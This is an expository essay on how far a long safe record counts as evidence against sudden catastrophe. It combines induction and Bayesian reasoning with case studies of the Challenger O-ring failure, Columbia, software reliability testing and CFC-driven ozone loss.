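# Judging predictions of sudden technological catastrophe after a long period of stability

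## What the argument says, and how a safe record bears on it

A prediction of sudden technological catastrophe is a forecast that a technology will abruptly do severe harm after a long period of doing little or none. Engineers warned of such harm from the seals on the Space Shuttle's boosters, and chemists from the gases in refrigerators and spray cans. Others have made similar predictions about economic growth, nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these predictions came true and some are still open.

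Disputes over these predictions tend to be about the technology's safe record, meaning the length of time or amount of use without the feared catastrophe. Defenders of the technology treat the record as evidence of safety, while critics answer that it would look the same shortly before a disaster. Either side can be right, depending on the kind of risk involved. The tools for working out which side is right come from probability theory and from the philosophy of induction, which studies reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

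### The form of the argument

Stripped of its subject matter, the argument runs as follows.

1. The technology has so far done no visible harm on the feared scale.
2. Something about it is changing or accumulating, such as the number of users, the amount of a by-product in the air or the power of a machine.
3. Past some point in that change, the harm will be sudden and large.
4. The change will reach that point unless somebody stops it.
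5. Therefore, unless somebody stops it, the technology will do sudden and severe harm.

The premise that the record has been safe does not support the conclusion. People who make the argument include it as a concession, because an opponent would raise it anyway. The support has to come from the claims that something is changing and that harm begins suddenly past a certain point. Change is often easy to check, for example by looking up sales figures or measuring the load on a beam. The claim about sudden harm is much harder to establish because nobody has passed that point yet, so it requires extrapolation, which is inference to conditions or times outside the range already observed.

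The claim that harm will come is separate from any claim about when. An inspector who finds that a bridge loses a little steel to rust every year can be confident that it will fall if nobody repairs it, without knowing whether that will take five years or forty. If the inspector predicts five years and the bridge is still standing in year six, the date was wrong, but rust is still weakening the bridge. A forecaster who gives no date can't be wrong about the date, but then no number of safe years could show the forecast to be false.

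It also matters whether the cause is sudden or only the effect. An earthquake is a sudden cause, whereas a reservoir that rises a centimetre a day is a steady one that does nothing to the valley below until the water comes over the dam. A technology's effects can likewise change abruptly even when nothing about the technology does, just as a drug can be harmless at one dose and lethal at ten times that dose. A steady cause does give forecasters something to measure before any damage occurs, such as the water level in the reservoir.

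### Hume's problem and Russell's chicken

David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, first published in 1748, asked what justifies the step from "bread has always nourished me" to "the next loaf will nourish me". Logic does not justify it, because there is no contradiction in the next loaf being poisonous. Experience does not justify it either, because anyone who expects past regularities to hold tomorrow on the grounds that they have held so far is already assuming that the future will resemble the past. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, presents this as a dilemma. An argument that nature is uniform either makes no appeal to experience, in which case it cannot rule out a change in the course of nature, or it appeals to experience and is circular.

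Hume's doubt about induction is too general to help either side in a dispute about technology. Someone who expects the reservoir to flood the valley relies on the past behaviour of water as much as a villager relies on the past dryness of the house. If induction fails, so do both forecasts. Hume's narrower remark is more useful: he wrote that the "secret nature" of a thing may change without any change in the qualities we can perceive, and that this does happen with some objects. People can investigate whether it is happening to a particular technology.

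The best-known illustration comes from Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell concluded that the chicken needed a subtler idea of how regular nature is, not that safe records are worthless. In the same chapter, *On Induction*, he held that repetition does make the next instance more probable, but that this probability is always relative to the available data and may change a great deal with more data. Someone who has seen only white swans has a sound argument that all swans are probably white, but should trust it less if they also know that colour varies within many animal species. By the same reasoning, a longer run of feedings would not have helped the chicken. It needed a different kind of information, which was what farmers keep chickens for. Had it known this, it would have had reason to be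 alarmed by every generous meal.

### Laplace's rule and what it assumes

For someone who knows nothing except the count of safe trials, there is a numerical answer to how much reassurance the count should give. It comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace (1902), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the English translation of a work of 1814. Suppose every trial has the same unknown chance p of passing safely, and that before any trials every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n safe trials in a row is pⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, that comes to 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 safe trials in a row comes to 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next trial is safe after n safe ones:

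(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After n safe trials, the chance of failure on the next trial is therefore 1/(n + 2). This is 1 in 12 after ten safe trials and 1 in 102 after a hundred.

The same assumptions give a lower chance of safety over longer periods. In *The Rule of Succession*, a history of the formula, Zabell (1989) shows that if the first n trials were safe, the chance that all of the first N will be safe is (n + 1)/(N + 1). After fifty safe years, a technology would have a 51/101 chance, about one half, of getting through the next fifty safely.

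Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He counted 5,000 years of recorded history as 1,826,213 mornings and put the odds of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. People have ridiculed him for this ever since. The same reasoning gives the sun only a 56% chance of rising every day for the next 4,000 years. But Laplace added at once that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's founding essay on this kind of reasoning, had already warned that such deductions suppose "a previous total ignorance of nature", as Zabell notes. The rule measures only the evidence from repetition, and hardly anyone arguing about a real technology knows so little about it that repetition is their only evidence.

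The rule also applies only if the trials are alike. Statisticians express this as exchangeability, which means that the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. Henderson describes it as a natural way of formalising the idea that the future resembles the past. For a technology, it would mean that a catastrophe was as probable in the third year as in the fiftieth. That may be reasonable for a machine that does the same job under the same conditions every year. It is hard to defend for a technology whose users, by-products or power keep growing, and a person predicting catastrophe will deny it. Laplace described the same difficulty with coins, writing that if we change the coin at every throw, the past "can shed no light upon the future".

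Technology may even make trials in general less alike. In *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, Ćirković and Walker (2021) argue that deliberate action can affect more and more of the universe, that things it can affect are harder to predict, and that our predictions will therefore get worse. Their example is Halley's Comet. Astronomers have better instruments and methods for forecasting its return in July 2061 than they had in 1945 for forecasting its return in 1986. Ćirković and Walker nevertheless think the 2061 forecast deserves less confidence, because by then many more governments and companies could knock the comet off course. Their argument gives some reason to discount long records but no reason to expect harm, so it does little to support a prediction of a specific catastrophe.

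### A worked example

Laplace's starting assumption gives zero probability to the hypothesis that there is no risk at all, so no safe record could make that hypothesis credible. The remedy is to give it some probability at the outset, an idea Zabell traces to a 1919 paper by Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch.

Suppose someone assigns a 50% probability to a technology carrying no risk and 50% to its having a hazard rate of 1% a year. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in the next year, given that none has happened yet. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Fifty safe years are certain if there is no risk, and have a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, if the hazard rate is 1% a year. The odds on "1% a year" therefore fall from 1:1 to 0.605:1,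 and its probability falls from 50% to 0.605/1.605, or about 38%.

That is a small change for fifty years of safety, because a technology with a hazard of 1% a year would more likely than not get through fifty years without a catastrophe. The chance of it getting through 300 years is 0.99³⁰⁰, about 0.049, so after 300 safe years the probability of "1% a year" falls to about 5%. A safe record is strong evidence only against hazards large enough that they would probably have caused a catastrophe by now, and even that evidence may be in doubt if the catastrophe would have left nobody alive to examine the record.

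The estimate depends a good deal on the starting assumptions. After the fifty years, this person should put the chance of catastrophe in the next year at about 0.4% (38% of 1%), while Laplace's rule gives about 1.9% (1 in 52) on the same record. We also can't decide what to do from a low probability alone because, as Huw Price (2023) puts it in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it.

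### Adding a threshold

Now add the hypothesis that the technology is harmless until some quantity reaches a threshold, a value at which its effect changes abruptly, and that it has not reached it yet. Under this hypothesis fifty safe years are certain, exactly as they are if there is no risk. The likelihood ratio between the two is 1, and the record cannot tell them apart. If the person starts by giving all three hypotheses equal probability, the figures develop like this:

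| Hypothesis | At the start | After 50 safe years | After 300 safe years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 33% | 38% | 49% |
| 1% a year | 33% | 23% | 2% |
| Harmless until a threshold not yet reached | 33% | 38% | 49% |

Three centuries without a catastrophe have made the threshold hypothesis more probable, because that record counts against a competing hypothesis. The hypothesis that there is no risk has gained just as much for the same reason.

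This reasoning supports predictions of catastrophe too easily, because it would support absurd predictions just as well. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to illustrate this kind of problem. *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton 2003) defines things examined before some future time t as grue if they are green, and all other things as grue if they are blue. Every green emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. If counting instances supports "all emeralds are green", it supports "all emeralds are grue" equally well, and so also supports the prediction that emeralds first examined after t will be blue.

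Anyone can fit a threshold hypothesis to the safe record of any technology. For example, someone could claim that bicycles are harmless until the world contains ten billion of them and catastrophic from then on. The whole history of cycling fits this claim perfectly. Such a hypothesis is therefore only as credible as other evidence makes it. The table's starting probability of one third was generous. If the bicycle hypothesis starts at one in a million and the other two hypotheses share the rest equally, no number of safe years will raise it above about two in a million.

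Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green". Norton replies that this symmetry holds only in contrived circumstances. Ordinarily, further facts separate green from grue, and any method that does more than count instances can use them. For instance, emeralds owe their colour chiefly to traces of chromium, and nothing we know about chromium suggests a change at time t. The reservoir is different because the height of the dam is a further fact that supports a threshold.

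An example from arithmetic shows how such facts can help. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, which is forty successes in a row. Based on those successes alone, Laplace's rule puts the chance of failure at the next step at 1 in 42. But the formula shows that failure is certain, because 40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41 × 41. Similarly, knowing the mechanism behind a technology can show that a threshold exists, and sometimes roughly where it is.

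The claim that a threshold is "not yet reached" is also suspect, because a forecaster can repeat it after every safe year. A forecaster who says in advance where the threshold might lie risks being wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no threshold exists and a 50% chance that one does, with its position equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units of use. If use reaches 50 units without harm, the probability that there is a threshold falls from 50% to 33%, because half of its possible positions have been ruled out. Yet the chance of hitting it in the next unit is about 0.67%, up from 0.5% for the first unit, because the remaining probability is concentrated on fewer positions. Zabell reports that the logician John Venn objected to Laplace's rule with examples in which past success makes future success less likely. Growing use under a possible threshold is another such example.

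### Four shapes of risk

The simplest case is a constant hazard, in which every year or every use carries the same chance of catastrophe. A safe record is then direct evidence about the risk, but it accumulates slowly. As a rule of thumb, it counts heavily against a given hazard rate only once it is about three times as long as the average wait that rate implies, which is 300 years for a hazard of 1% a year and 3,000 years for 0.1% a year.

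In a hidden build-up, the cause grows while the measured harm stays near zero, so the danger has to be judged from a record of the cause rather than a record of harm. A threshold is a feature of how an effect depends on its cause. The reservoir has both a hidden build-up and a threshold, but either can occur without the other. A single overloaded lorry can push a bridge past its limit in an afternoon, with no build-up. Asbestos did its damage over decades before the cancers appeared, and the illness required no sharp threshold in exposure.

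Deliberate concealment differs from the other cases because somebody or something produces the safe record on purpose. A spotless record can then be evidence of danger. If an honest cashier's till fails to balance, through ordinary mistakes, on one day in a hundred, the chance of 300 balanced days in a row is about 5%. A careful thief who falsifies the till slips can make it balance every day, so 300 balanced days are about twenty times as probable with the thief as with the honest cashier. If one cashier in a thousand is such a thief, the perfect record raises the probability of theft from 0.1% to about 2%. Theft remains unlikely, but more balanced days would make it more likely. The shop's owner could get reassuring evidence only by counting the stock at a time the cashier could not foresee.

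## The Space Shuttle: twenty-four successful flights as evidence of safety

Between April 1981 and January 1986, NASA launched the Space Shuttle 24 times and brought every crew home. The twenty-fifth launch, on 28 January 1986, killed the seven people aboard *Challenger*. *The Cause of the Accident*, a chapter of the official inquiry's report, found that hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. The Shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight. Engineers had been warning about that kind of joint for more than eight years. Managers had replied, in effect, that the Shuttle had flown with the problem before and returned safely.

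### The seals and the people who doubted them

Each booster was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. Two thin rubber O-rings sealed each joint between cases, and putty shielded them from the heat. When engineers filled a case with water under pressure in 1977, the joint bent open by up to 0.052 inches, although the designers had expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze it tighter. *An Accident Rooted in History*, part of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, describes the response to the test. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, did not believe the opening would cause significant trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster project, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Three months later he drafted a memo warning of gas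 leaks and "catastrophic failure".

The opening could lift the second ring, the backup, off the metal it was supposed to press against. In December 1982 Marshall's managers accepted this and reclassified the joint as one whose failure alone could destroy the Shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup there, so its headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983.

On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the O-rings to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody had expected the gas to touch the rings.

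### How damage became a safety margin

After the tenth flight returned with two eroded O-rings in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed. Marshall's problem report concluded that the erosion was no reason to stop flying. Later tests showed that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, told the Commission that this was about two and a half times the worst erosion seen in a joint between cases.

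In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman attacked this reasoning. Erosion on one flight had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman wrote that engineers build bridges to carry three times the expected load, but if the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design called for no cracks. He also criticized the erosion formula because it came from fitting a curve to data rather than from understanding the gas and the rubber, and some of the data points lay at twice the value on the curve.

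Feynman's bridge analogy doesn't quite settle the matter. Surviving damage is some evidence that a system can tolerate that much damage, as well as evidence that its designers have misunderstood something. How reassuring it is depends on whether anyone can explain why the damage stopped where it did. Thiokol had an explanation, and it predicted that O-ring erosion would not exceed 0.090 inches, a limit that a flight could prove wrong.

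On a shuttle flight in April 1985, an O-ring in the joint between a booster and its nozzle eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and hot gas reached the backup ring and eroded that too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, responded with a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger's last. He said that the leak check before launch had used too little air pressure, so putty had hidden a bad seal, and the pressure was doubled. But engineers at both NASA and Thiokol, which made the boosters, knew that higher pressure blew holes in the putty and that gas reached the rings through such holes.

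Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, drew a different conclusion. That July, he wrote to his vice president that if the same thing happened in a joint between cases, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would cause loss of life. Thiokol set up a team to redesign the joint while the Shuttle continued to fly.

### What 24 flights could show

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

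The flight record alone gave little reason to prefer one of these estimates over another. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 26 chance of failure on the next flight after 24 successes. A statistician who prefers not to assume anything about the risk beforehand can instead calculate the highest risk that would not make the record surprising. This is about 12% per flight, which would still leave roughly a 5% chance of 24 successes in a row. The table shows how different levels of risk fit the record before *Challenger* and the record over the whole programme, which ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights.

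| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses in 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 13.5 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% | 5.4 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.00135 | about 1 in a million |

The 24 successes had a probability of 99.98% under the managers' estimate of the risk and 79% under the engineers', so they favoured the managers' estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.27. Someone who thought the two estimates equally credible in 1981 should have given the managers' a probability of 56% after those flights. The loss of *Challenger* then favoured the engineers' estimate by a thousand to one.

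The Shuttle program had two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5. This is close to the engineers' estimate, but with only two losses, the underlying risk could easily have been from about 0.2% to 5% per flight. NASA also redesigned the joint after 1986, so the 135 flights were not repeated trials of the same design.

The record of earlier solid-fuel rockets was better evidence, and it was available at the time. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets, since the count included failures caused by errors in new designs. He thought a rate better than 1 in 100 was possible with special care, but doubted that 1 in 1,000 was attainable. Each Shuttle carried two solid-fuel rockets, which roughly doubled the risk. NASA officials answered that the older rockets had carried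 no people, and that with a crew aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

He also pointed out that a machine with a 1 in 100,000 risk of failure should produce only uneventful flights. A risk of about 1 in 100 would tend to show up before a disaster, as faults and near failures, and the Shuttle's flights had shown plenty of both. The crew came home on all 24 flights, but the record looks much worse once the condition of the O-rings is taken into account.

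Feynman's risk estimate for the Shuttle's liquid-fuel engines shows how to use such a record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and 3 in the second, and engineers seemed to have cured most of the causes. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise, or about a 1 in 500 chance per engine on a 500-second mission. This is still extrapolation, but it uses the faults and their declining rate, not only the absence of a crash.

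### Launching outside the record

All these calculations treat the twenty-fifth flight as another trial of the same kind, but its joints were much colder. They were at about 31°F (−1°C) on the morning of *Challenger*'s launch, compared with 53°F (12°C) at the coldest earlier launch.

Engineers had reason to think that cold mattered. On the 53°F flight, in January 1985, soot got past the main rings in two joints between cases, and Boisjoly described the grease behind them as black as coal. Thiokol then tested how well a squeezed ring sprang back as the metal moved away from it. At 100°F it kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers stopped. The backup ring would reliably seal only in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition. The tests showed a way for the joints to fail that got worse as the temperature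 fell, but they did not prove that a cold joint would leak, since shuttles had survived flights at 75°F.

The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that they would not recommend launching below 53°F. The inquiry's chapter *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reproduces testimony about the call. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. Thiokol then left the line for half an hour, during which a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the company returned to the call, it recommended launching.

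Lund said afterwards that he and his colleagues had ended up trying to prove that the motor would not work, when normally they had to prove that it would. They could not have proved this. Feynman told Boisjoly at the hearings that five of the seals had held even on *Challenger*, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. The engineers only needed to show that the risk was too high, and they had more data to support that than they used.

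Those discussing the history of ring damage looked at the launch temperatures of the seven flights that had suffered it, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. They left out the flights without damage, which seemed irrelevant to its cause. The Commission included those flights and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. (The boosters from one of the twenty sank before anyone could inspect them.) If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would have been about 1 in 250.

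All four cold flights came after NASA had raised the pressure of the leak check on those joints, and damage became more common after that change, rising from one of the first nine flights to six of the next fifteen. The higher pressure may have contributed to the damage, but it doesn't easily explain why, among the fifteen later flights, all four cold ones had damage and only two of the eleven warmer ones did. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest would all be among the six damaged only about once in 90 times. The possible effect of the pressure change is another reason not to treat the 24 flights as identical trials.

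A curve can turn these counts into a forecast. Simonoff (1999) lists, for 23 flights, the temperature and how many of the six main rings in the joints between cases had suffered damage. The usual tool for such data is logistic regression, which assumes that each degree of cooling multiplies the odds of damage by the same factor. If p is the chance that a given ring is damaged at temperature T in Fahrenheit, the curve that best fits Simonoff's counts is

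ln(p/(1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 T

The estimated chance of damage to each ring is about 5% at 70°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F. At 31°F, the expected number of damaged rings is about five of the six.

Ring damage does not always destroy a Shuttle, so Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley also estimated the chance of catastrophic failure in a 1989 paper. They fitted logistic curves to data from the flights before the accident, then estimated the chances of the later steps by which erosion of a main ring could lead to failure of the backup. They put the chance of such a failure at 13% or more at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. Cherry reprints the paper's introduction as a teaching example in *Challenger*.

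The 13% may not be reliable, because it depends on an extrapolation that Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call "enormous". The earlier flights covered 53°F to 81°F, a range of 28 degrees, and the forecast goes 22 degrees below it. The flight data can't show whether the curve keeps its shape at those temperatures. Damage might level off in the cold, or rise faster than the curve predicts once the rubber becomes too stiff to move. Three test motors fired on the ground at 40°F to 49°F had shown no damage, which gave the managers' position some support. But those motors lay horizontally, and the Commission criticised the test programme for not reproducing flight conditions.

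Cold rubber springs back more slowly, the four coldest flights had all suffered damage, and no flight had tested the joint near freezing. These facts justified waiting for warmer weather whether the true risk was 5% or 30%, because a delay would have been minor compared with an accident.

### How far a run without failures can reach

Suppose that conditions do stay the same. The question of how much a failure-free run can prove has been worked out most fully for software, which engineers now rely on in aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. They assume that it fails at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer has no prior knowledge of that rate. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is then

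t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure imply only an even chance of another thousand. Similarly, under Laplace's rule, 24 safe Shuttle flights implied only about an even chance of 24 more.

This result makes very high reliability hard to establish by testing. Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testers with no prior knowledge of the program's reliability would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, before they could estimate its median time to failure at a billion hours.

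An observer with prior knowledge can start from a stronger belief. In the simplest version of the calculation, that knowledge counts as b hours of earlier failure-free running, and the median time to the next failure becomes b + t₀, where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours in the test. Someone who wants a median of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must therefore supply the other 999,000 from prior belief, and the test contributes only 0.1 per cent of the total.

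So nearly everything depends on what could justify the belief. For ordinary machinery, Littlewood and Strigini cite simplicity, designs that can bear more stress than they will ever undergo, and new models that differ little from trusted old ones. Experience with similar products also counts, provided the new product is truly comparable. They found all of these grounds weaker for software, which has no clear equivalent of a heavier load and can fail on a rare combination of inputs.

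The boosters show how the argument from similar products can go wrong in hardware too. Thiokol had based its joint on that of the Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. A contractor with Titan experience told Marshall in 1984 that more than a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure. But in the Titan, tightly fitting insulation took most of the pressure from the burning fuel, while in the Shuttle the rings took it. The Shuttle's joint was also longer, to make room for a second ring, and this made it bend more. These differences made the Titan's record weak evidence that the Shuttle's joint was safe, and the same contractor thought the Shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's.

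Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed the question two decades later. Cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main constraint was now whether the simulation and the checks on its output could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini argued that the limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate varies with the system and the evidence, and rejected the fixed numerical limit that others had attributed to them. They also gave more weight to the "probability of perfection", the probability that a program contains no fault that could make it fail. Proofs and careful checking of a simple program are evidence for perfection rather than for any particular failure rate. If this evidence justifies 90% confidence in perfection, the program has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs, a claim that no number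 of test hours alone could support.

A rubber ring in a jet of hot gas cannot be perfect in this sense, so the prior has to come from physics. *An improved approach for flight readiness assessment* describes such a method for spaceflight. Engineers model how a part fails, use the model to derive a range of failure probabilities, and revise these by Bayes' rule as results come in from tests and flights. If Thiokol had treated its 0.090-inch limit this way, the ring that lost 0.171 inches would have been strong evidence against the model.

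### Normalization of deviance, and *Columbia*

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of why competent people kept accepting the damage. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called the process the "normalization of deviance". By her account, each time the seals behaved in a way the design did not allow, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again. That judgement became the standard for the next case of damage. In her view, NASA's managers did not knowingly gamble with lives or break their own rules, but a series of small, defensible steps led to a position that nobody would have accepted at the start.

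The testimony supports much of this. Mulloy agreed with a Commission member that the criteria for flying had loosened as the erosion got worse. Even Boisjoly, the fiercest opponent of the launch, said he had been comfortable with the Shuttle flying under normal conditions, meaning those it had already met.

*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's harsher view that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell their superiors or to act in time. The evidence for this is mixed. Senior officials in Washington had a detailed briefing on the erosion in August 1985, which is hard to reconcile with a cover-up. Yet those responsible for the final decision on *Challenger* did not know about the launch constraint or its six waivers. Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal, either. Bob Ebeling,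 another Thiokol engineer, began a report in October 1985 with "HELP!" and thought that the company should stop shipping motors. Vaughan's account explains the managers' confidence better than it explains why these objections had no effect, which also had to do with rank and schedule pressure.

The concept also does not identify which accepted fault will be fatal. Feynman found that standards for the Shuttle's main engines had slipped in the same way. Inspectors had discovered cracks in turbine blades, which the original standard would have counted as failures. The revised standard counted only broken blades, so officially no engine had failed. Yet the engines worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight, and none ever caused the loss of a Shuttle. Slipping standards are a reason to distrust a safe record, but not enough to conclude that disaster is near. Standards also did not slip everywhere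 at NASA. The group that checked the flight software treated every error found in late testing as serious, and Feynman rated its work very highly.

The loss of *Columbia* was a second test of Vaughan's idea. During the launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. When the Shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got in through the hole, and all seven crew members died. Under the design rules, nothing should have come off the tank and hit the Shuttle. But foam had come off on most flights, and because technicians had always been able to repair the damage, managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem.

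People had worried about the heat shield for years. The National Academy of Engineering's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (2004) describes a study of its tiles that began in 1988, after astronauts and a NASA safety official raised concerns. In *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, Boisjoly had complained that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol had adequately reconsidered after *Challenger* how it judged risk. The second accident resembles the first closely enough to strengthen Vaughan's case, but the investigators drew on her work when they described it, so their verdict is not wholly independent support.

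The two accidents differ, however, in what they show about safe records as evidence. *Challenger* launched in colder weather than any earlier flight. *Columbia* was destroyed by a hazard that earlier flights had also faced. Foam had broken off the same part of the tank on several of them and had happened not to hit anything vital. A long record under ordinary conditions was the right evidence for that kind of risk, but the record was still too short. NASA had flown 87 missions in a row without a loss since 1986, and if the risk on each flight was 1 in 100, the chance of a run that long was about 42%.

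## The ozone hole: sudden damage after decades of apparently harmless use

People used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans for more than forty years without finding any harm. The Shuttle's O-rings, by contrast, came back damaged from several flights before the joint failed on *Challenger*. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. The spring ozone over part of Antarctica then fell by a third in less than a decade. The chemists were right about the cause, but nobody had forecast that the worst loss would be so fast or that it would happen over the South Pole.

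### A safe refrigerant

Most refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks of these gases could kill. Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, developed CFCs as a replacement that was neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1930 he demonstrated one to the American Chemical Society by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. The demonstration was fair, because CFCs react with almost nothing and so are safe to have in a kitchen.

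Chlorofluorocarbons stay in the air for a very long time because they barely dissolve in rain or seawater and sunlight near the ground does not break them down. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found one of them in the air all over the Atlantic. He and his colleagues wrote in 1973 that its presence was "no conceivable hazard". That was true for anyone breathing the air at the concentrations he measured.

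### The argument of 1974

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what eventually happened to the gas. The amount in the air roughly matched everything that industry had ever made, so nothing near the ground was removing it quickly. They concluded that CFCs drift upwards until, at heights of 20 to 40 kilometres, they meet ultraviolet light strong enough to break them apart. This releases chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

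Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and forming chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, a free oxygen atom removes the oxygen from the chlorine monoxide, and the chlorine can react with another ozone molecule. Because the cycle does not use up the chlorine, a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The cycle stops for a while when chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone. Chemists call such a compound a reservoir. Much of the later dispute over the size of the danger was about how much chlorine the reservoirs held.

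Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. If emissions are steady, a gas accumulates until its yearly loss equals its yearly emissions, so a gas that lasts 100 years levels off at 100 years' worth of emissions. In 1974 the air held about five years' worth of CFC production, so even if sales stopped growing, the amount would rise to between ten and thirty times the 1974 level. Sales were growing fast. American production of CFCs had risen by 8.7% a year in the 1960s, which doubles output about every eight years.

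Nobody using a spray can could notice this build-up. CFCs also take years to rise to the height where sunlight destroys them, so the damage would lag behind sales. Molina and Rowland warned that if anyone observed an effect on ozone, it would keep getting worse for some time, and recovery could take as long as the gases lasted.

Molina and Rowland didn't know how much ozone CFCs would destroy. For comparison, they used an earlier estimate that exhaust from a fleet of high-flying aircraft would destroy 6% of the world's ozone. At 1972 production rates, CFCs would eventually release about as many chlorine atoms as those aircraft would release molecules of nitric oxide, and chlorine destroys ozone more efficiently. They acknowledged that their calculations covered only reactions between gases. They wrote that almost nothing was known about how chlorine might react on the surfaces of particles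 in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that contains most of the ozone.

### Forecasts of a slow loss

Scientists could test much of this theory without waiting for ozone to disappear. Laboratories measured how fast the reactions occurred. Balloon flights in 1975 showed that CFC concentrations decreased with height as the theory predicted, and a year later instruments detected chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but their use in refrigeration and foam continued to grow.

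Forecasts of how much ozone would be lost overall were much less stable. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that emissions continuing at the same rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the world's ozone. Its estimate rose to about 16% in 1979 and fell to between 2% and 4% in 1984, as chemists measured reaction rates more accurately. All these figures described a gradual thinning over many decades, and the 1984 estimate gave people less reason to worry than the 1979 one.

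DuPont, the largest CFC producer, objected in 1979 that nobody had detected any ozone depletion and that the forecasts were computer projections based on uncertain assumptions. Both statements were true. But according to the models, early losses would be too small to distinguish from natural variation, so the lack of measured depletion was about as probable if the models were right as if CFCs were harmless. With a likelihood ratio close to 1, it was hardly evidence for either side.

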